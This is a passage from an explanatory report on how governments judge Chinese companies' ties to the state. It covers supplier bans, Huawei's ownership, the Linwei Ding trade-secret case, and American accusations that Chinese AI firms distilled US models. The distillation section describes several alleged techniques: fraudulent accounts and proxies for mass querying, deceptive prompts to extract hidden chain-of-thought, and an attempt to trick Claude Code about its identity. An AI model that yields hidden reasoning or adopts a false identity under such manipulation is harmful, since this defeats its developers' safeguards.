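The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's sales using powers that come from a 2019 executive order on information technology. The rules cover technology from anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a foreign adversary. A company meets this part of the test just by being headquartered or incorporated in China or Russia.

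Officials must then find that the transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk", which depends on what the product does and how much access it has. The Commerce Department consults other agencies and issues a preliminary decision, and the supplier has 30 days to reply or propose safeguards. The Defense Department had given Hesai no chance to respond. Commerce can also restrict a whole category of products. A January 2025 rule bars certain Chinese and Russian software from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, and requires no separate finding about each manufacturer.

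### European and British judgements

The European Union has left most decisions on telecoms suppliers to its members. Under guidance from 2020, they assess a supplier's ownership, its links to a foreign government, the laws of its home country and any checks on official power there. They also assess its products and its ability to keep supplying them. In 2023 the European Commission concluded that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but many members had not restricted them. In January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules for removing high-risk suppliers from mobile networks.

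In Britain, a minister can designate a telecoms supplier when this is necessary for national security, and must consult the supplier first where practicable. The minister can consider, among other things, the supplier's ownership, its home country's government and the quality of its products. Ministers designated Huawei in October 2022 and ordered network operators to remove its equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

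British officials judged Huawei high-risk in January 2020 but decided they could manage the risk by limiting its share of the network. They decided to ban it that July, after American export controls cut Huawei off from its usual chips and made the security of its future equipment harder to assess. A listing in one country can therefore lead to a ban in another with no new evidence about the company's ties to its government.

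### China's own lists

China's commerce ministry created an "unreliable entity list" in 2020 for foreign companies that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that cut off or discriminate against Chinese firms in breach of normal market principles. Listed companies can lose the right to trade with or invest in China. The ministry first used the list in 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary that had sold arms to Taiwan. The ministry can take a company off the list if it corrects its behaviour.

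This test concerns how a company treats China, not whether its home government owns or directs it. China's cybersecurity reviews of technology purchases look more like Western supplier rules. Reviewers consider whether someone could use a product to steal data or disrupt a system, and whether political or trade disputes could interrupt its supply. They did not publish the technical evidence behind their 2023 decision against Micron's chips.

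China also answers American listings with its own. On 22 June 2026 two ministries restricted 56 American entities, probably in response to the new military list, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

### Huawei under each test

Huawei's parent company has two registered shareholders. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1%, and a trade union committee holds the rest for more than 100,000 current and retired employees. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that the employees do not own the company in the usual sense. Their contracts entitle them to a share of its profits, but they cannot sell their holdings to outsiders and normally have to give them up when they leave. Chinese unions answer to a national federation that the Communist Party controls. Balding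 and Clarke concluded that the state may effectively own Huawei if its union committee works like other Chinese unions.

Huawei replied that the committee is only a legal vehicle for employee shareholding, which it needs because Chinese law limits how many shareholders a company can register. Employees with holdings elect representatives, who choose the board, and Ren can veto some important decisions. Huawei said the union has no role in running the business.

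Balding and Clarke are right that Huawei's trade union committee, not its employees, is the legal shareholder. Their conclusion that Huawei may be effectively state-owned depends on union officials being able to use the committee's power as shareholder, and nobody has published an example of them doing so. Control most likely rests with Ren Zhengfei, the founder, and a small group of senior managers.

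State money is easier to show. Huawei's credit lines from China Development Bank were worth $10 billion in 2004 and $30 billion in 2009. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support, mostly credit and tax relief. Huawei disputed the figure, and other countries also subsidise credit for their exporters.

No government has published an order from Beijing instructing Huawei to spy or steal. In 2012 Reuters reported that a review for the White House had found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China. A secret order could still exist, but most of the tests for state direction or military links do not require one.

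| Test | Result for Huawei | What matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Listed in May 2019 | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
| Affiliates Rule | Would cover its majority-owned foreign subsidiaries | Share ownership; rule suspended until January 2027 |
| Chinese military companies | Listed | Close association or state research help would be enough |
| Commerce rules on foreign technology | Meets the first part | Headquarters in Shenzhen |
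| EU assessment | Commission calls it higher-risk; members decide | Links to the state, home country's laws |
| British designation | Designated in October 2022 | National security, including the effect of American sanctions |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Prosecutors have not charged it | Substantial state ownership, control or sponsorship |

ExecutiveGov names Huawei among the companies on the June 2026 military list. The dispute over its shareholding makes little practical difference to that listing. Even if the union committee were an arm of the state, Huawei would not automatically meet the ownership test, because the union federation is not one of the bodies Congress named. Huawei could also qualify as a private company, through a close association with the industry ministry or help from a state research programme.

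### The AI companies accused in 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying the abilities of American AI models, "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is not a designation and carries no trade restrictions. The two main American lists cover the six companies unevenly.

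| Company | Entity List | Chinese military companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Parent apparently not listed; reported subsidiary added in November 2026 | Listed in June 2026; suing |
| DeepSeek | Committee approved it in 2025; unpublished in June 2026 | No listing reported |
| Z.AI | Listed in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu | No listing reported |
| Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun | No listing reported | No listing reported |

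None of these listings was a response to the alleged copying. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu for helping China to modernise its military through AI research. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported that the department gave a similar reason for adding the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in a round that did not include DeepSeek. The Alibaba company is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a Singapore subsidiary. It was one of the seven accused in November of posing a chip diversion risk.

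Alibaba denies any military ties but remains on the Pentagon's China blacklist. On 26 October a federal judge in California barred the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The judge wanted to examine the department's evidence before ruling on the listing itself, Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reported.

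### Listing the wrong firm or missing the right one

WuXi's experience shows the harm of listing a company on bad evidence. Within ten days of the June list, customers were asking questions, and some soon paused projects or moved their work elsewhere. A drug company that has moved a programme to another supplier is unlikely to move it back. WuXi also cannot normally recover its losses, because the government is immune from most claims for damages. American customers lose a supplier, and other American companies may suffer from China's retaliation.

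Broad criteria make this kind of error more likely. DJI was one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers in 2020, so the title is weak evidence that a particular company works for the military. If the Defense Department treated every such company as a candidate, it would have to choose among them on other grounds, which it might never publish.

Failures to identify state-directed firms are harder to measure because they can go unnoticed. Until someone discovers its role, such a firm can keep buying American chips or selling equipment to the government. In Hesai's case, officials argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by moving assets into new entities. The judges were not persuaded that a publicly traded company already on the list would do this. This is a more realistic concern for small private companies. In 2025, an American official alleged that DeepSeek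 had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips.

How much evidence a government should need to list a firm depends on what the listing does. A government can reasonably refuse to buy from a company on suspicion, because it can usually find another supplier and the company keeps its other customers. Cutting a manufacturer off from equipment it cannot replace does far more damage and should require better evidence. Yet under American law, firms on the military list can now expect to see the unclassified evidence in advance and can challenge it in court, while firms on the Entity List usually face heavier restrictions and have fewer rights.

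The committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration withheld their names for diplomatic reasons. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that American officials consider it safe.

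## Accusations of theft from American AI companies

In September 2026, American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. No court has examined that accusation, and it is unclear whether distillation counts as theft under American law. In a more conventional case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing files about the company's AI data centres to benefit China, but a judge later overturned the part of the verdict about China.

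### How distillation works, and when companies object

In distillation, developers send questions to a powerful "teacher" model, collect its answers, and train a "student" model to give similar ones. The student can learn particular skills, such as writing code, for much less than it cost to train the teacher. If the developers also collect the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, the student can learn how the teacher reaches its answers. The developers do not get the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

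AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in many countries.

The dispute is about how Chinese developers get answers from American models. The leading American companies forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese developer who wants their models' answers therefore has to break the terms and usually hide its identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI described intermediaries that conceal where requests come from and pools of shared subscriptions. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) also describes fraudulent accounts. A curious engineer might ask a few hundred questions, but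 someone who sends requests day and night through a group of personal subscriptions is probably collecting training data.

### What the agencies alleged

The agencies wrote in their advisory of 8 September 2026 that, since at least late 2024, the six companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Company | When | American models allegedly used | What the company allegedly wanted |
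| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Mainly Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o, with many others | Software engineering and maths for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for its Qwen models |
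| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The Z.AI details come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies also accused MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

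Not everything on the lists is obviously improper. OpenAI released one of the models that Moonshot allegedly used, GPT-oss-20b, for anyone to download and run, so a developer would not need a false account to collect its answers.

The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. That is hard to reconcile with the quantities involved. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, and a few billion tokens are a tiny fraction of that. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The claim is more plausible for post-training, when developers later refine particular skills with much less data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected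 measures against distillation to affect post-training for interim releases, and limits on computing power to affect the pretraining of flagship models.

### DeepSeek and the dates

In the advisory, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But three of the twelve came out after that period: Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

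Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain only part of this. The company last updated R1 in May 2025, so none of the three American models can have contributed to any released version of it. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, late enough for V3.2 to have used all three. If the agencies counted V3.2 as V3, the list makes sense, but the period they gave is several months too short. They seem to have used the name M2 just as loosely, writing that MiniMax drew on Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. They presumably meant an update to M2.

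The dates matter most for the original V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, because those models made DeepSeek famous. Of the American models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had clearly been released by then, and neither was a reasoning model like R1. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy for reasoning at the time, is not on the list. DeepSeek has denied copying o1. During peer review of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text.

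The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Many investors and journalists took the figure for the full cost of the model, but DeepSeek had stated in its V3 technical report that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

The agencies published no request logs, account records or internal messages for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the companies they covered in most detail. Some of the skills listed for DeepSeek, such as "functional creation optimization", read like labels translated from a company's own files. If the agencies have such files, their evidence is much better than what they published, but they did not say where their information came from. Some of it may have come from the American AI companies. The Next Web's *Ex-Google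 engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House had promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies may have shared theirs in return. In that case, the advisory would partly repeat the companies' complaints instead of confirming them.

The date errors suggest that nobody checked the list carefully, and they make its model-by-model detail less reliable than it looks, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

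### The companies' own counts

Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February 2026. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held about 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. DeepSeek may have drawn more heavily on other companies' models, but 150,000 exchanges are probably too few for Claude to have been central to its training.

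In September Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The increase may reflect more copying, better detection, or a count that covers more companies, since Anthropic was by then also accusing Z.AI. OpenAI had complained publicly about DeepSeek since January 2025. More recently, VOA reported, OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and that some of those involved had ties to Moonshot, a more cautious claim than blaming Moonshot itself.

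An AI provider can see the requests, payment details and timing, so it is well placed to recognise a coordinated campaign, but it can't see how the answers are used afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long argued for tighter chip controls on China, so an outside check of their logs would be more useful than another of the companies' own counts.

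The most specific charge against Moonshot is the agencies' allegation that it trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, telling Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation. Both statements could be partly true, because a company can change its architecture and also train on a competitor's answers.

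### What "awareness" claims

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". This means that officials probably knew about the copying, which is the second of the five degrees of state involvement. The agencies did not claim that the Chinese government ordered, paid for or carried out the copying. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55% to 80%, though the agencies did not say whether they were using it in that sense.

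They published no evidence for the phrase, but other sources make it plausible. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Some of the records describe Chinese researchers using American models to produce training data. But a government can promote a common technique without knowing that particular companies use false accounts to do it.

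Chinese officials knew of the American complaint before the advisory. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the data collection might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, according to an American official, but made no firm commitment. The talks took place about a year after DeepSeek allegedly gathered data for R1 and V3, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing knew at that earlier time.

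State money is easier to trace for some of the six than for others. Investment funds linked to several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Zhuhai, invested in Z.AI in 2025, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. City funds that invest in an AI company support its work in general, and nobody has shown that they knew how it got its training data.

### Why copied outputs may not be stolen secrets

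AI companies can hardly claim that their models' ordinary answers are trade secrets, because they sell those answers to anyone who pays. In the Ding case, the Justice Department said Google protected its secrets with badge-controlled buildings, logged file transfers, confidentiality agreements, and access limited to employees whose jobs required it. No AI company protects ordinary answers that way, because it could not then sell them. American law also lets people learn a trade secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, which is called reverse engineering.

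A company could answer that these developers did not obtain the product lawfully, because American trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret and a false account involves misrepresentation. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta also held that a company might misappropriate a competitor's database by using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from it, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. By analogy, a large enough collection of a model's answers might reveal something secret about the model. The analogy is imperfect because the copied quotes were entries from the database itself, while a student model contains none of the teacher's weights.

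The claim is strongest for hidden reasoning. OpenAI generally shows customers a summary of its models' chain of thought and withholds the full text. Someone who extracts that text with deceptive prompts obtains information that the company tried to keep secret. That information looks much more like Tappy's specifications than like an answer on a customer's screen.

Other laws fit no better. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and providers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. A claim for breach of contract would be simpler to win, but the provider would have to find the person behind a false account and collect damages in China. Prosecutors might argue that the false accounts amount to fraud. American AI companies also copied much of their own training data from authors and publishers without permission, which weakens their moral complaint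 but has no bearing on whether a customer broke a contract.

### Threats and actions since

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation crossed "the line into IP theft". By early December, no charges, sanctions or listings had been reported against any of the six companies for distillation. American officials considered restricting DeepSeek, but *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) attributes this to the company's support for the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. The Entity List would still be the easiest penalty to use, because officials would only need to find a risk to American interests.

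The agencies put most of the burden on the AI companies. They advised the companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with cloud providers and each other, and quietly give suspected copiers altered or less useful answers. But a legitimate business with heavy, steady use could be mistaken for a distillation campaign and pay for worse answers without knowing it. The agencies did recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

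Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has restricted foreign data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies headquartered in China. VOA reported that some operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing. Such dependence on chips suggests that distillation is not the core of these companies' work.

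### Google's files and a start-up in Shanghai

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023 he copied internal documents to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on another company's chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Someone with these files would know a great deal about how to build the machine that trains a model, but the seven categories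 of secrets in the charges did not include model weights, which make up the trained model itself.

In June 2022, less than a month after Ding began copying Google data, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI computing clusters. He did not tell Google about either company. In a document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group that November, the company claimed experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

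Google did not notice the copying for about 19 months, although it logged file transfers. It detected an upload that Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December, and three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier copying. Security camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China.

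### The evidence about the Chinese state

After an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft, covering seven categories of secrets. Prosecutors linked him to the Chinese government mainly through his plans for Zhisuan. He had cited the State Council's 2017 AI policy in a presentation to investors, and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. In a memo, Zhisuan proposed selling services to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also argued that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities build a supercomputer and develop AI chips.

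None of this shows that an official asked Ding for Google's files or knew he had them, but the charge depended only on what Ding intended or knew. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's argument that a government must have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions, ruling that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding had the required intent when he copied the files (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the order). Ding copied them between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023 onwards. A prosecutor had argued at a hearing that Ding might have formed his plan to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer his earlier intent from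 what he did months later.

Prosecutors could have made a better argument from Ding's download of the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, when he had applied to the talent programme or was about to. Chhabria doubted that the download was part of the earlier crime, and said that prosecutors had never told the jury it was a separate theft. His ruling therefore leaves open whether someone who first copies files for himself and later decides to use them for a government could be guilty of economic espionage. Prosecutors in a future case would need to charge and argue the later act separately.

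The poor quality of Ding's plan also counted against the espionage charges. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a state. The same reasoning could also favour a skilled thief working for a government, who might leave less evidence of that link than Ding did.

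On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The recommended range was zero to six months, which probably means the court found little measurable financial loss to Google. Chhabria thought that range too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal. Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who pursued GE's engineer, had received a 20-year prison sentence.

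Both sides are appealing. If the Justice Department wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial. On the current record, the Chinese state might have benefited from Ding's theft, and he later hoped for its support, but no evidence shows that it helped him with the copying.

### Sanctions without a state

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023, which punishes foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not they have ties to a government. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the companies' shares or debt but do not freeze their assets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved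 in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

MiraclePlus has more to lose from the sanctions than Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers say was already defunct. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, built MiraclePlus out of the Chinese branch of the American start-up programme Y Combinator. Prosecutors alleged that in November 2023 Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for investment. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Its denial could be consistent with the agreement if no money changed hands. The agreement came months after Ding finished copying the files, and the State Department's announcement, as reported, included no evidence that MiraclePlus knew they were stolen.

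China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and threatened unspecified measures. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the ministry said China's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. The 2023 law would be harder to use against the companies accused of distillation, because the State Department would first have to treat a model's answers, or its hidden reasoning, as trade secrets.

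## What the cases share and where they differ

In seven of the nine cases, officials, prosecutors or investigators accused a government of some role. In five of those, the accusation goes further than the public evidence. The table uses the five degrees of state involvement set out at the start. Where nobody has proved a theft, the degree describes only the state's tie to the company or project.

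| Case | Technology | Relation to the victim | Method | Degree the evidence supports | Highest degree alleged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangang and DuPont | White pigment process | Would-be competitor | Bought designs from a consultant with ex-DuPont staff | Supports | Carries out (hacking) | Consultant convicted; prosecutors dropped the company's case |
| Huawei and Cisco | Router software | Competitor | Source code on a disk from an unknown person | Benefits | None | Settlement; later part of the 2026 trial |
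| Huawei and T-Mobile | Phone-testing robot | Supplier | Engineers with laboratory badges | Benefits, slightly | None | $4.8 million civil award; Huawei guilty of conspiracy in 2026 |
| Sinovel and AMSC | Wind turbine software | Main customer | Hired the victim's engineer | Supports, modestly | Carries out (a later break-in) | Sinovel guilty of theft |
| Jinhua, UMC and Micron | Memory chip designs | Newcomer, through a partner | Partner hired Micron's engineers | Supports | Supports | UMC pleaded guilty; judge acquitted Jinhua |
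| C919 suppliers | Jet engine designs | None (intelligence service) | Hacking and recruited employees | Carries out | Carries out | One officer convicted; hackers never tried |
| Kaspersky | Classified American files | Software supplier | Antivirus uploads | None shown | Carries out (hacking) | Sales ban, no charges |
| Lattice, Kuka and Nexperia | Chips and robots | Bidder or owner | Lawful purchase | Supports, in varying amounts | Directs, by implication | One deal blocked; Nexperia's owners in court |
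| AI companies | Model outputs | Customers, allegedly under false accounts | Mass questioning | Benefits; city funds support Z.AI | Knows | No charges |

Every claim that a state carried out a theft involves hacking, and no trial has tested any of those claims. The only state officer a court has ruled against is Xu Yanjun, who worked in person.

### Customers, suppliers and competitors

In five of the nine cases the accused company had, or sought, a business relationship with the victim. The pattern is weaker among thefts that a conviction or guilty plea has tied to a particular victim. Of those victims, only AMSC lost its technology to a customer, supplier or partner. Pangang and Jinhua had no dealings with the owners of the technology, and the Brooklyn verdict doesn't identify which of Huawei's alleged victims the jury had in mind.

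More consistently, the owner sold a product but not the knowledge behind it. DuPont kept its process to itself, AMSC its source code and T-Mobile its robot. Huawei's engineers in China began sending detailed questions a month after T-Mobile refused to sell. The pattern partly reflects the law, because information that an owner freely sells is not a trade secret. It is still useful to a company that has just refused a licence, since the interested party may keep trying.

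### Insiders and hackers

Current or former employees supplied the technology in the Pangang, Sinovel and Jinhua cases, and in the case of Google engineer Linwei Ding. At T-Mobile, the insiders were visitors with badges. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), Darren Tromblay of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls insiders "the most damaging vector" in Chinese espionage generally.

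The aerospace hackers are the main exception to the reliance on insiders. They allegedly needed one at the French engine manufacturer but not at an Arizona parts maker. Distillation doesn't require an insider either.

Court cases probably exaggerate the importance of insiders. An engineer who copies files leaves evidence in access logs and on a laptop, and often lives where police can arrest him. A hacker in Jiangsu is beyond their reach, and the victim may never notice the break-in. The cases show that insiders can defeat protections that stop hackers, such as AMSC's offline server, but not which route does more damage in total.

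Tromblay also argues that Beijing coordinates hackers, human agents and companies, including nominally private ones. The aerospace campaign fits that description best, because officers allegedly worked with hackers, insiders and specialists from state-owned companies. But in the Sinovel and Huawei cases, the evidence points to staff seeking what their own employers needed.

### Why companies and individuals fared differently

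American prosecutors have won convictions against Chinese companies for ordinary trade secret offences, but not for economic espionage. Sinovel and Huawei lost at trial. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, was fined $50 million for conspiring to steal Motorola's technology. The economic espionage cases against Pangang and Jinhua both failed.

Prosecutions of individuals have had more mixed results than this contrast suggests. Juries convicted Walter Liew, Xu and the GE Power engineer Xiaoqing Zheng. A jury in Rochester, New York, also convicted Ji Wang of economic espionage and trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Fiber laser expert convicted by a federal jury of economic espionage*. But judges rejected the espionage charges against Ding and the Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin. Companies can also be convicted, as the jury that convicted Liew found his small Californian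 firm guilty of economic espionage.

The difficulty of proving intent to benefit a foreign government could explain the outcomes for Ding and Jin, who were both guilty of theft. It does not explain the outcome for Jinhua, because the judge also acquitted the company of conspiring to commit ordinary theft.

The buyer's knowledge is a better explanation for the Jinhua outcome. Liew and Ding handled the stolen material themselves, so prosecutors did not need to trace knowledge from one organisation to another. Jinhua and Pangang both bought through someone else, so their guilt depended on what they knew or had agreed to. The successful cases against companies support this explanation. Prosecutors had Sinovel's messages to the engineer it hired and Huawei's emails about the robot. In Hytera's case, one of seven indicted employees pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, according to the Justice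 Department (2026). The other six are still wanted.

The companies were also tried without the people who had allegedly done the stealing. The Korea Times reported that no executive or employee stood trial in the Huawei case, and none did in the Sinovel or Jinhua trials. Their absence makes it harder to show what a company's managers knew, unless the managers put it in writing.

Delay probably hurt the Pangang case, since a company can contest a summons for years without anyone in jail. Sidley attributes the difficulty of proving the case partly to its "decades-old cross-border conduct" and says criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result against a foreign competitor. Sidley's account of the obstacles is reasonable, but they may not be why prosecutors gave up.

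Two failed cases are also too few to show that companies are generally harder to convict of economic espionage than individuals. The count also leaves out companies that settle, as UMC did when it pleaded guilty in exchange for prosecutors dropping the espionage charges. The record supports the explanation about buyers' knowledge for Jinhua, but no single explanation for Pangang.

### The cases that reached prosecutors

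Nobody knows how much economic espionage goes undetected. Alex Nowrasteh, who analysed identified spies for the Cato Institute (2021), told MIT Technology Review that "we don't know the total universe" of people who have tried it. Which cases are known also depends on where investigators looked.

From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department focused especially on China through its China Initiative. The magazine's reporters compiled a database of 77 Initiative cases, of which only 19, about a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned researchers accused of hiding Chinese affiliations from American funding agencies. These figures are approximate because the department never published a full list of cases or clearly defined what counted as one. The share of cases with espionage charges also understates the share that involved spying, since prosecutors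 charged the aerospace hackers only with computer crimes.

The cases against researchers often failed. In the year before the Initiative ended, the department dropped eight cases against Chinese-born researchers, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. In one of them, an Energy Department official told prosecutors that Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had not been required to disclose the affiliations they accused him of hiding, and they dismissed the indictment two weeks later. The total number of dropped Initiative cases would also include those from earlier years and those against defendants in other fields.

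The department denied choosing defendants by ethnicity. It ended the Initiative in February 2022 after a review found that it had fuelled a "harmful perception" of bias, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The institute argues that the programme failed to catch spies or curb state-sponsored theft. The low share of espionage charges supports part of that criticism, but the number of thefts the programme deterred is unknown.

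Studies of earlier prosecutions also raise the question of bias. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), produced with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, covered 276 individuals charged in 190 cases between 1996 and 2020. It found that Chinese and Asian defendants received sentences twice as long as those of defendants with Western names. An earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, used a random sample of 136 cases from 1997 to 2015 and concluded that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent.

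Neither result establishes why the disparity exists. Longer sentences could reflect more serious offences, and an acquittal or dropped charge may mean only that the evidence was too weak, not that the defendant was innocent. But if prosecutors need less evidence to charge a Chinese defendant, the court record will overstate China's share of industrial espionage.

The number of investigations suggests a much larger problem. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said that over 2,000 investigations focused on the Chinese government's attempts to steal information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). That is more than ten times the number of Economic Espionage Act cases in Kim's 25-year study. Some investigations presumably find theft that prosecutors can't prove or don't want to reveal, while others find nothing. Wray's figure also includes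 theft of government information, which trade secret cases don't cover.

### Counting espionage outside the courts

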